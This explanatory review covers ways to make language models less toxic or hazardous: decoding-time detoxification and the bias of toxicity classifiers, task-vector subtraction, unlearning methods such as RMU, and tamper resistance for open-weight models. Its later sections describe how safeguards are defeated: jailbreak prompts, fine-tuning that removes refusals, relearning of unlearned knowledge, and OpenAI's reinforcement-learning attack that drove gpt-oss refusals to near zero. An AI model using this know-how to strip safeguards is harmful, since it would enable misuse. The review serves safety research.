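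Welbl and colleagues also got good results with a much simpler method. They had the model generate up to four continuations, checked each with a toxicity classifier, and returned the first that passed, or the least toxic if none did. This lowered the score on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, far below PPLM's 0.25. Most continuations of non-toxic prompts are already harmless, so a few attempts are usually enough to find one that passes. On toxic prompts, the score with this filter was 0.31.

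### The bias of toxicity classifiers

All of these scores depend on Perspective API, a classifier trained on human-labelled online comments. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgement on 100 samples of GPT-2's output and agreed with it 80% of the time. That would be good enough for a rough comparison of methods if the errors were random, but classifiers of this kind systematically overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African-American English.

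In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace this to two problems in the training data. Many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear in them unusually often. The people who label the comments are also often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse.

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts learn what to avoid from similar data. A method can therefore lower its toxicity score partly by avoiding text about certain people or in certain dialects, and a scorer with the same bias will count this as success.

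Xu and colleagues measured how well detoxified versions of GPT-2 could predict harmless tweets, calculating perplexity on the tweets, not on the models' output. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English, the comparison dialect, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Plain GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African-American English that it had on White-Aligned English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

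Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the general rise in perplexity probably comes from the mismatch between the comments used for training and the tweets used for testing. But human raters also noticed a difference when they compared the detoxified models' continuations with plain GPT-2's. The prompts were the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. More than 80% of the raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. All of the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

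Further training on non-toxic text produced the same bias, so changing the weights does not avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues argue that any method will inherit the bias from biased examples. They warn that people who speak African-American English may have to switch dialects to get good service from a detoxified system. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam, illustrates the other harm they describe.

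Welbl and colleagues found the same loss of coverage in a larger model, for text about marginalised groups and in their dialects. DeepMind (2021) reports that the model also got worse at predicting text in general as detoxification got stronger, though human raters saw no notable difference in grammar or comprehensibility.

The toxicity scores also became less meaningful as they improved. After Welbl and colleagues applied strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the remaining high scores, so lowering them further might only remove harmless text. The test itself caused some errors, since twenty tokens may be too little context to judge a remark, and cutting a text off at a fixed length can split a word so that the text ends in "ass".

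The proposed remedies mostly concerned measurement and data. Welbl and colleagues recommended longer continuations without incomplete final sentences, and used human ratings as the main standard. Xu and colleagues suggested better labelling, which costs more, and training methods that are less sensitive to biased labels, though they considered even the best of these far from perfect. Liu and colleagues hoped for systems that could adapt to different users, for example by treating reclaimed slurs appropriately. Their result with 650 comments makes this more practical, but someone still has to decide which comments count as toxic.

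### Results on newer models

GPT-2 is seven years old, so its scores are weak evidence of how much control a recent model needs. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested GPT-2 alongside three newer open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2-2B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. All are small by current standards. The researchers used pretrained versions without safety training because these are more likely to produce toxic text, so the results don't cover finished chatbots.

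Even without safety training, these models were rarely toxic on ordinary prompts. With three attempts per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, Llama produced a toxic continuation for 0.3% of the 23,679 prompts in the BOLD dataset, and Qwen for almost none. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore focused on the 1,199 most challenging prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) uses the same 1,199 prompts to test models built on Llama 2 7B, including some for medical and financial questions.

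Their own method, TIDE, works on the prompt. A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding. TIDE makes small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation from each altered version and scores each continuation for toxicity. It uses the scores to estimate which direction would reduce toxicity, shifts the embeddings that way and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The shifts are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the user's original words. TIDE doesn't change the weights or how the model chooses each token, so it is closely related to decoding-time control but not an example of it.

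The main comparison was with RAD, a 2023 decoding-time method that uses a separate reward model to score possible continuations. The table gives the share of challenging prompts for which at least one of three continuations was toxic, with perplexity in brackets. RAD's strength setting is 75.

| Base model | No control | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 (4.13) | 0.066 (6.25) | 0.003 (5.53) |
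| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588 (3.36) | 0.085 (5.01) | 0.002 (4.57) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.295 (4.28) | 0.067 (5.33) | 0.003 (4.20) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617 (3.54) | 0.098 (5.19) | 0.060 (5.21) |

On GPT-2, the older methods did worse. GeDi reached 0.250, and DExperts, the clear winner in 2021, reached only 0.562. The low temperature may be the reason. It concentrates almost all the probability on one or two tokens, which is how Saglam and Kalogerias explain the failure of another method, SASA. DExperts would have the same problem because it only reranks the base model's most likely tokens.

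RAD only partly reduced toxic output. At a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, Qwen produced at least one toxic continuation for 64% of the challenging prompts without control and for 49% with RAD at a strength of 100. TIDE reduced that share to zero, but it needed several extra generations for each score.

TIDE's near-zero rates are partly due to its design, because it uses Perspective's scores as its guide and stops once the score drops below 0.5, the same cut-off the test uses. As a check, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and compared TIDE with RAD at similar perplexity. TIDE's average maximum toxicity was then only slightly lower than RAD's on Llama (0.123 against 0.127) and GPT-2 (0.114 against 0.121), but much lower on Qwen (0.091 against 0.237). TIDE is also slower, averaging 9 seconds per prompt on Llama against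 1 second for RAD.

Saglam and Kalogerias reran every older method because Perspective's scores change over time, which makes published figures from different years hard to compare. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after December 31, 2026. Researchers will then be unable to rerun older methods with Perspective and will have to test later ones with a different scorer.

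## How do methods that change the weights remove harm?

A decoding-time method recomputes its correction for every token. Several weight-level methods start from nearly the same correction but build it into the weights once, so generating text requires no extra computation. Methods that target hazardous knowledge go further and try to disrupt the internal calculations that a harmful answer depends on.

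### Subtracting the effect of toxic training

DExperts fine-tunes an anti-expert on toxic text and subtracts its logits during generation. Task arithmetic also fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, but it subtracts the change in the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). If θ stands for all the weights of the base model, the method is

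τ = θ_toxic − θ

θ_new = θ − λτ

The list of differences, τ (tau), is the task vector. The number λ (lambda) sets how much of it is subtracted, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying several values on held-out data. Suppose toxic fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.62. Its entry in the task vector is 0.12, and at λ = 0.5 the new model's weight is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.44. The same subtraction applies to every weight.

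Task arithmetic is closely related to DExperts. If a weight change is small, the logits change roughly in proportion to it. Adding τ to the weights takes the logits from z to the toxic model's z⁻, so subtracting λτ should change them by about −λ(z⁻ − z). The new logits are then

z_new ≈ (1 + λ)z − λz⁻

This is the DExperts formula without an expert, with λ in place of α. The approximation gets worse as the subtraction gets larger, because a network with many layers does not respond in proportion to large changes.

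Ilharco and colleagues made the task vector for GPT-2 Large from online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then generated 1,000 texts with each version of the model.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
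| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

These percentages count single texts, so they are much lower than scores that count prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Subtracting the task vector cut the share of toxic texts by five sixths and barely affected how well the model predicted Wikipedia. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters and not just its size. Gradient ascent, which reverses training to make the toxic comments less probable, stopped the toxic output by destroying the model.

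Task arithmetic produces an ordinary model of the same size as the base model, so it takes no more compute to run, whereas DExperts runs two extra models for every token. The correction holds under any decoding rule, and everyone who downloads the model gets it. But task arithmetic is less flexible, because the developer fixes λ before publishing the weights, while someone running DExperts can change α for each request.

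The method has worked less well on newer models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction did not detoxify Llama 2 7B effectively. The toxic task vector shares components with the vectors for unrelated tasks, so subtracting enough of it to reduce toxicity also harms reasoning and general knowledge. The paper instead compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part they don't share. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks. The expert in DExperts similarly cancels out everything about the toxic comments except their toxicity.

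### Training a model on corrected predictions

A logit correction can also supply the answers for further training. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) used this method to try to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B behave as if it had never seen the Harry Potter books. The method took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 hours to train the original model.

"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" explains why gradient ascent is a poor way to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Suppose a passage reads "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is Harry'". Making the last word less probable mostly teaches the model that "my name is" does not introduce a name. If the text says that Harry's best friend is Ron, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer. The model has to be trained toward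 a plausible alternative, ideally whatever a model never trained on the books would predict.

To estimate that prediction, Eldan and Russinovich first did the opposite of unlearning. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, and called it the reinforced model. Tokens that became more likely in this copy probably have something to do with Harry Potter. The corrected logits are

z_generic = z − α · max(0, z_reinforced − z)

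with α = 5. Without the max, this would be DExperts without an expert again, with the reinforced model as the anti-expert. The max means that the correction only ever lowers logits. Suppose the text is "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", and the reinforced model raises the logit of "Ron" from 5.0 to 5.8 and lowers that of "her" from 3.0 to 2.6. The corrected logit of "Ron" is 1.0, and "her" stays at 3.0 and becomes the more likely word.

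The correction fails when the base model already assigns an answer such high probability that more training hardly changes it. Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second source of generic predictions. They used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 expressions typical of the books, with a neutral substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They ran the base model on the passages with these substitutions, applied the correction to the resulting logits, and took the top token at each position. They then fine-tuned the base model to predict these tokens from the original passages. The model thus learned to continue a sentence about Harry as it would continue one about a boy called Jon.

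After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the books. Scores on general benchmarks dropped slightly, for example from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

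Most of the drop in familiarity came from the translated names. The logit correction alone lowered familiarity much less and had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The translations alone could reach the same familiarity score as the two together, but they lowered general benchmark scores more.

The model retained some knowledge of the books. It still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it could supply the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their tests, which consisted of prompts, might miss knowledge that a more determined search would find, so they published the model for others to probe. They also doubt that the method would transfer easily to non-fiction. The Harry Potter books are full of invented names that a program can find and replace, but a textbook mostly contains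 ideas expressed in ordinary words.

### Turning the correction into training text

DExperts needs models that share a vocabulary, and task arithmetic needs models with the same architecture. UniDetox, which Lu, Isonuma and colleagues describe in *UniDetox* (2025), avoids both requirements by converting the correction into ordinary text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to get a toxic model, and then generated text x that scores highly on

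s(x) = log p(x) − log p_toxic(x)

Here p is plain GPT-2 XL and p_toxic is the toxic version, so the text is much more probable under the plain model than under the toxic one. As in DExperts, a cut-off removes tokens that are unlikely under the plain model. Any model can then be fine-tuned on the resulting text.

Lu and colleagues show why this should work with the same small-change approximation that connects DExperts and task arithmetic:

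s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p(x)

The score of a text x is computed from ∇ log p(x), the direction in which training on x moves the weights, and τ, the toxic task vector. The score is high when training on x moves the weights away from toxicity, so fine-tuning on high-scoring text has roughly the same effect as subtracting τ.

Lu and colleagues also compared the three forms of the correction on larger models. They tuned DExperts and task arithmetic separately for each model but used the same text and settings for UniDetox on every model. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, with perplexity in brackets. The prompts are about people with disabilities, a group that the hate speech used for training did not cover.

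| | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.82 (17.30) | 0.53 (10.69) | 0.49 (8.56) |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.65 (28.19) | 0.25 (28.71) | 0.35 (9.91) |
| Task arithmetic | 0.56 (25.89) | 0.47 (32.71) | 0.47 (9.39) |
| UniDetox | 0.17 (10.62) | 0.27 (7.85) | 0.26 (7.70) |

The approximation does not hold well, because DExperts and task arithmetic give different results. Task arithmetic was better on OPT but had almost no effect on Llama 2, where DExperts still helped. Task arithmetic was also hard to tune. The same setting, λ = 0.14, raised perplexity to 26 on OPT and to 276 on Falcon.

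UniDetox's low perplexity makes it look better than it is, because the text also became more repetitive. On Llama 2, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.42 to 0.24, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. With a learning rate one fifth as high, UniDetox kept most of the variety but only lowered toxicity from 0.49 to 0.45. So a developer who puts the correction in the weights avoids running extra models but still has to give up some quality to reduce toxicity.

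### Scrambling the model's view of hazardous texts

Task arithmetic, *Who's Harry Potter?* and UniDetox all start with a model trained on the unwanted text and use how its weights or predictions differ from the original model's. *The WMDP Benchmark*, published in March 2024, introduced a method that works on the values computed inside the network instead. The method was first called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), then revised and renamed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).

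Each layer of a transformer produces a vector for every token, which the next layer takes as input. These vectors are the model's representations of the text. RMU fine-tunes the model so that the representations of hazardous texts become useless to later layers, while those of ordinary texts stay the same. It does this by minimising the sum of two numbers, called losses.

The forget loss is

L_forget = average over tokens t in the forget set of ‖h_new(t) − c · u‖²

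Here h_new(t) is the representation of token t at one chosen layer of the model in training. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed, and c sets the length of the target vector c·u. The loss is the squared distance between the representation and this target, so training pushes the representation of every token in a hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. In the experiments, making the representations unusually large in an early layer made it hard for later layers to process them.

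The retain loss is

L_retain = average over tokens t in the retain set of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

where h_old(t) comes from a frozen copy of the original model. It penalises any change in how the model represents harmless text. The full loss is L_forget + β · L_retain, and the setting β determines how much the retain set counts. RMU computes the loss at a single layer, ℓ, and updates the weights only in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ, which saves memory. The weights of all the other layers stay exactly as they were.

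The biosecurity forget set contains research papers related to the benchmark's questions, and the cybersecurity forget set contains documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. Training never uses the questions themselves, so a lower score has to come from losing knowledge of the subject. The developers did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to its general abilities.

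CUT and RMU differ mainly in their target direction. CUT derives its direction by contrasting the model's representations of prompts that describe the model as a novice in the hazardous subject with those of prompts that describe it as an expert, while RMU uses a random direction.

Later methods change the target's length or direction. Adaptive RMU, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) summarises, sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original representation instead of using a fixed c. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random direction with one associated with true statements. The resulting models lost hazardous knowledge and also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The choice of direction can therefore affect behaviour unrelated to the forget set.

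### What the 2024 tests found

The first results were for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023. CUT lowered its accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The figures for RMU are similar, at 31.2% for biosecurity, 28.2% for cybersecurity and 57.1% for MMLU. RMU also worked on the larger Yi-34B, where biosecurity fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU from 72.6% to 70.6%.

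Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of them on biosecurity, only lowered accuracy to 43.8%. It also cut the model's MT-Bench score for conversation from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU.

A low score could mean that the weights still contain the answer but the model doesn't output it. To test this, the developers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's representations at every layer. They trained the probes on half of the questions, and on the other half the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will make a model answer. It got an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

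Both results are weaker than they may appear. A linear probe can find only information laid out in a simple way, and RMU trains the model to give every hazardous token nearly the same large representation, which could hide small differences that still exist. The GCG test used only one question from each subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that RMU does not stop anyone from retraining the knowledge into an open model, so it presents the method mainly as a protection for closed models.

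There was better evidence that the questions are a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. While writing the benchmark, the developers set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Overall MMLU accuracy drops only slightly, but the losses are larger in a few subjects. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that Zephyr kept its accuracy in college biology and computer science but lost much of it in virology and computer security. The MMLU questions on these two subjects are introductory. A nursing student or a network administrator might need the answers, but an attacker would have little use for them.

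Part of the reason is that the retain set came from Wikipedia articles on general topics, which contain no information about where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins. The developers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but they found that RMU worked better with a retain set very different from the forget set, since training on closely related texts could teach the model the unlearned material again.

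*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) expresses this problem mathematically. Its method, UUE, allows changes only in directions that representations of the retain set hardly use. The part of the forget set that UUE can change is N·H_F, where H_F is the matrix of representations of the forget set and N is the matrix that keeps only the allowed directions. If harmful and harmless texts use exactly the same directions, N·H_F is zero and UUE cannot change anything. A looser threshold for "hardly use" lets UUE change more of the forget set but puts more of the retain set at risk. Introductory and advanced virology probably use many of the same directions, so better training alone may not separate them.

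### Unlearning scores in late 2026

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested UUE against older methods on several models, still including Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The table puts their Zephyr results beside those from 2024. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable alternative to gradient ascent, and UUE-L is a version of UUE that trains fewer parameters.

| Zephyr-7B | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
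|---|---|---|---|
| CUT (2024) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| RMU (2024) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| RMU (2026 test) | 64.5 → 40.9 | 44.5 → 30.4 | 60.8 → 42.4 |
| NPO (2026 test) | 64.5 → 48.2 | 44.5 → 34.1 | 60.8 → 44.0 |
| Gradient ascent (2026 test) | 64.5 → 24.7 | 44.5 → 24.3 | 60.8 → 24.3 |
| UUE-L (2026 test) | 64.5 → 35.8 | 44.5 → 33.1 | 60.8 → 49.3 |

Gradient ascent lowered the score on hazardous knowledge to chance, but the MMLU score collapsed too, so the model had lost almost all its knowledge. In the 2026 test, UUE-L had the best balance between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general knowledge, but it still lowered the MMLU score by more than 11 points and left the biosecurity score well above chance.

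The two rows for RMU are hard to reconcile. RMU removed more hazardous knowledge in the 2024 test than in the 2026 test, yet it lowered the MMLU score by one point in 2024 and by 18 in 2026. Wang and colleagues say they used published settings for the older methods where these were available, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The results for Yi-34B show a similar discrepancy. UUE lowered the model's biosecurity score to 45.2% with MMLU at 71.0%, which beats RMU in the same test, but in 2024 RMU lowered it to 30.7% at almost the same MMLU score. These results make it hard to argue that the trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving MMLU scores has improved much in two and a half years.

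UUE stores its changes in adapters, small extra matrices inserted between parts of the network, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because removing the adapters restores the original model. For a public release it would be a weakness, because anyone who downloaded the model could remove them. A developer could avoid this by multiplying the adapters into the neighbouring weights before publishing.

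Much recent research focuses more on how long unlearning lasts than on the score right after it. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, for example, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) aim for models that resist relearning but can still learn new tasks.

### Erasing toxicity from the representations

Researchers have also changed representations to reduce toxicity, the harm that DExperts was built for. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues argue in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) that most training against toxic output only suppresses it. The model's representations of toxic and harmless text remain distinguishable, so a little more training can bring the behaviour back. Their method, REPO, tries to remove this distinction.

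REPO trains on prompts that each come with a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small classifier looks at the representation of each token in the model's last layer and estimates whether it came from a toxic continuation. The classifier trains to get this right, while the language model trains to make it fail. The language model minimises

β · L_retain − (1 − β) · L_classifier

L_classifier is the classifier's error, and the minus sign means that the language model's loss falls as this error grows. L_retain is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on the harmless continuations, the same measure that PPLM uses to stay close to the base model. β balances the two terms. After training, the classifier is no longer needed.

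PPLM and GeDi need a classifier that can tell toxic text from harmless text well enough to steer the output, whereas REPO changes the model so that a classifier can't tell their representations apart. The reasoning is that a transformer computes its logits directly from the last layer's representations. If a toxic continuation has the same representation as a harmless one, the next-token probabilities must also be the same, so the model cannot continue the toxic text.

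On GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered the average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 28. Applying the classifier to each token separately seems to matter. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues first averaged the representations over short stretches of text, the changes spread to harmless tokens and the balance between toxicity and quality got worse.

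REPO was compared with four other methods that fine-tune the model. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred continuation more probable relative to the unwanted one, while NPO trains only on the unwanted continuation. RMU and Circuit Breakers change representations, and both were designed for hazardous knowledge or requests, not toxicity. A fifth baseline subtracts a toxic direction from the activations during generation. The table gives average toxicity right after training and again after a small amount of further training on toxic examples.

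| | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| REPO | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.215 → 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.439 → 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.356 → 0.579 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.332 → 0.678 | 0.412 → 0.402 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity before and after relearning on both models. Relearning undid about 29% of its improvement on GPT-2 and about 15% on Gemma, compared with 46% and 25% for DPO. After relearning, Gemma treated with RMU and GPT-2 treated with Circuit Breakers were more toxic than the original models. Further training on harmless text brought back almost no toxicity with REPO, but with DPO on Gemma it brought back as much as training on toxic examples had.

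The relearning test was brief, so a persistent user could probably restore more toxicity than these figures show. The figures also suggest that "erasure" is too strong a word, at least for GPT-2. Another test changed no weights and only cancelled the average shift that REPO had made in the representations. This brought toxicity back up to 0.308 on GPT-2 but had almost no effect on Gemma. Making one small classifier fail does not prove that the information is gone, since a different classifier might still find it.

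It is also unclear whether REPO is better than DExperts at reducing toxicity in an unmodified model, because REPO's baselines do not include DExperts and their results use different measures. REPO's toxicity scores come from Perspective API, and its quality tests use Wikipedia text and academic questions. A model could do well on all of these and still have the bias that Xu and colleagues found in earlier detoxified models.

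## Why did open-weight release move attention to the weights?

Public release seems a good reason to put safeguards in the weights, because users of an open-weight model can switch off any decoding-time safeguard. The history only partly fits this reasoning. Researchers developed the decoding-time methods PPLM, GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2, whose weights were public, and *The WMDP Benchmark* proposed unlearning, which changes the weights, mainly for closed models.

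### Who runs the decoder

Someone who runs DExperts on their own computer can turn it off, which also saves money because two fewer models have to run. A customer of a closed model can't do this, because the program runs on the developer's servers. The developer can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules, and fix problems found after release for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

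OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss. People download the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and nobody can recall those copies or monitor them centrally. Watermarks, which help identify the model that produced a text, are also easy to avoid when they depend on a special decoding rule, because the user can switch to an ordinary one.

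So if a developer wants every copy of a model to carry some protection, the protection has to be in the weights. It may still not hold, because the user can change the weights too. But that is harder than deleting a line of code, since fine-tuning takes training data, some skill and computing time. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make the work laborious.

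A developer could also hold back part of the model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so no user can run the whole model alone. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a trial stage before full release. Splitting the model slows text generation because the two machines have to exchange data for every token. Researchers also don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

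### From GPT-2 to tamper resistance

OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, because it was worried about misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. The decoding-time methods date from these years and mainly targeted toxic wording. They rely on the person running the model to want harmless text, which is a reasonable assumption for a company with a chatbot. Someone who switched off DExperts on GPT-2 would get more toxic text, but people can write insults without a language model. Public weights also helped this research, since PPLM needs access to the network's internals.

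The idea of a safeguard that survives modification appeared in *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022). Henderson and Mitchell observed that the main ways to limit misuse were policy tools such as restricted access and export controls. They proposed "task blocking", which means training a model to be hard to adapt to a harmful task but still useful for others. Their method was for models like BERT, which read a whole passage at once and don't generate text token by token.

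*The WMDP Benchmark* followed in March 2024, and its diagram of unlearning shows a closed model under attack. The attacker either jailbreaks the model with a prompt that gets past its refusals or fine-tunes it on harmful data through the developer's API. As a defense, the developer removes the hazardous knowledge from the model before serving it, so a jailbreak gains the attacker little.

*The WMDP Benchmark* also suggests giving the public the unlearned model while approved virologists and security professionals use the original. This only works if the developer controls access. The paper mentions removing hazardous knowledge from models before release, but the purpose is to stop later versions from keeping it by accident. It leaves deliberate relearning in open models to future work.

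Tamper resistance became an explicit aim for open-weight text generators in August 2024. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They knew of no earlier method that made such a model robust to changes in its weights, though several other groups were trying to protect refusals from fine-tuning at about the same time.

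### How much did open release explain?

GPT-2 suggests that open release alone was not enough to move attention to the weights. Its weights were public from 2019, yet the best-known work on controlling it left them unchanged. Open release seems to have become a strong reason to change the weights only once models contained information that a malicious user would want.

Preference training probably explains most of the move away from steering each token. People or another model compare possible answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers of closed chatbots used it to make their models helpful and teach them to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* described refusal training as the primary safeguard against malicious use. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, developers of open-weight models often adapted safeguards already used in closed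 models.

Much of the safety work was already in the weights before anyone asked whether it would survive public release. Developers may have put it there partly because they pay for training only once. Refusal also suits harmful requests better than token-level correction does, because the model can respond to the meaning of the whole request, while token-level correction mostly changes the wording of the answer.

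Leading developers of closed models still use controls outside the model, though they have mostly stopped steering individual tokens. Casper and colleagues report that these developers combine training with classifiers that screen for harmful content and with enforcement of their usage rules.

Growing concern about hazardous knowledge explains what researchers tried to remove, but that concern alone does not require changing the weights. The developer of a closed model can instead put a classifier in front of it to block questions about weapons.

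*The WMDP Benchmark* argues for unlearning because jailbreaks can get past refusals and filters, so it's safer for the model not to have the harmful knowledge at all. This reason applies to both closed and open models. With open models, an attacker may not even need a jailbreak prompt, because a few steps of fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

Public release best explains the demand for lasting removal. If every developer had kept its models closed, preference training would still have spread, and jailbreaks would still have been a reason to unlearn hazardous knowledge. But developers would have had much less reason to make the unlearning survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Some customers can fine-tune closed models through an API, but the developer can inspect their data or unlearn the knowledge again before serving the fine-tuned model. The developer can't do either once it has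 published the weights.

This ranking is based on dates and on researchers' published reasons. Both are weak evidence of what caused a whole field to change, and the causes also reinforced each other.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for durable removal gets stronger as open models become more capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they lag behind closed models. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

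| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 93 days behind, a lag that grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed labs may have had equally strong models in private for longer.

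Other estimates of the lag are somewhat higher. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index of general capability between January and May 2026. For cybersecurity, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

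The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One explanation is that open models do unusually well on tests their developers can see. Even on the longer estimate, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model would reach open models within about a year, if the pattern holds for that ability.

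### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that other developers had estimated harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates only describe the model as released, and an attacker can retrain it.

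The researchers therefore did the retraining themselves. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, the first step, reduced refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact.

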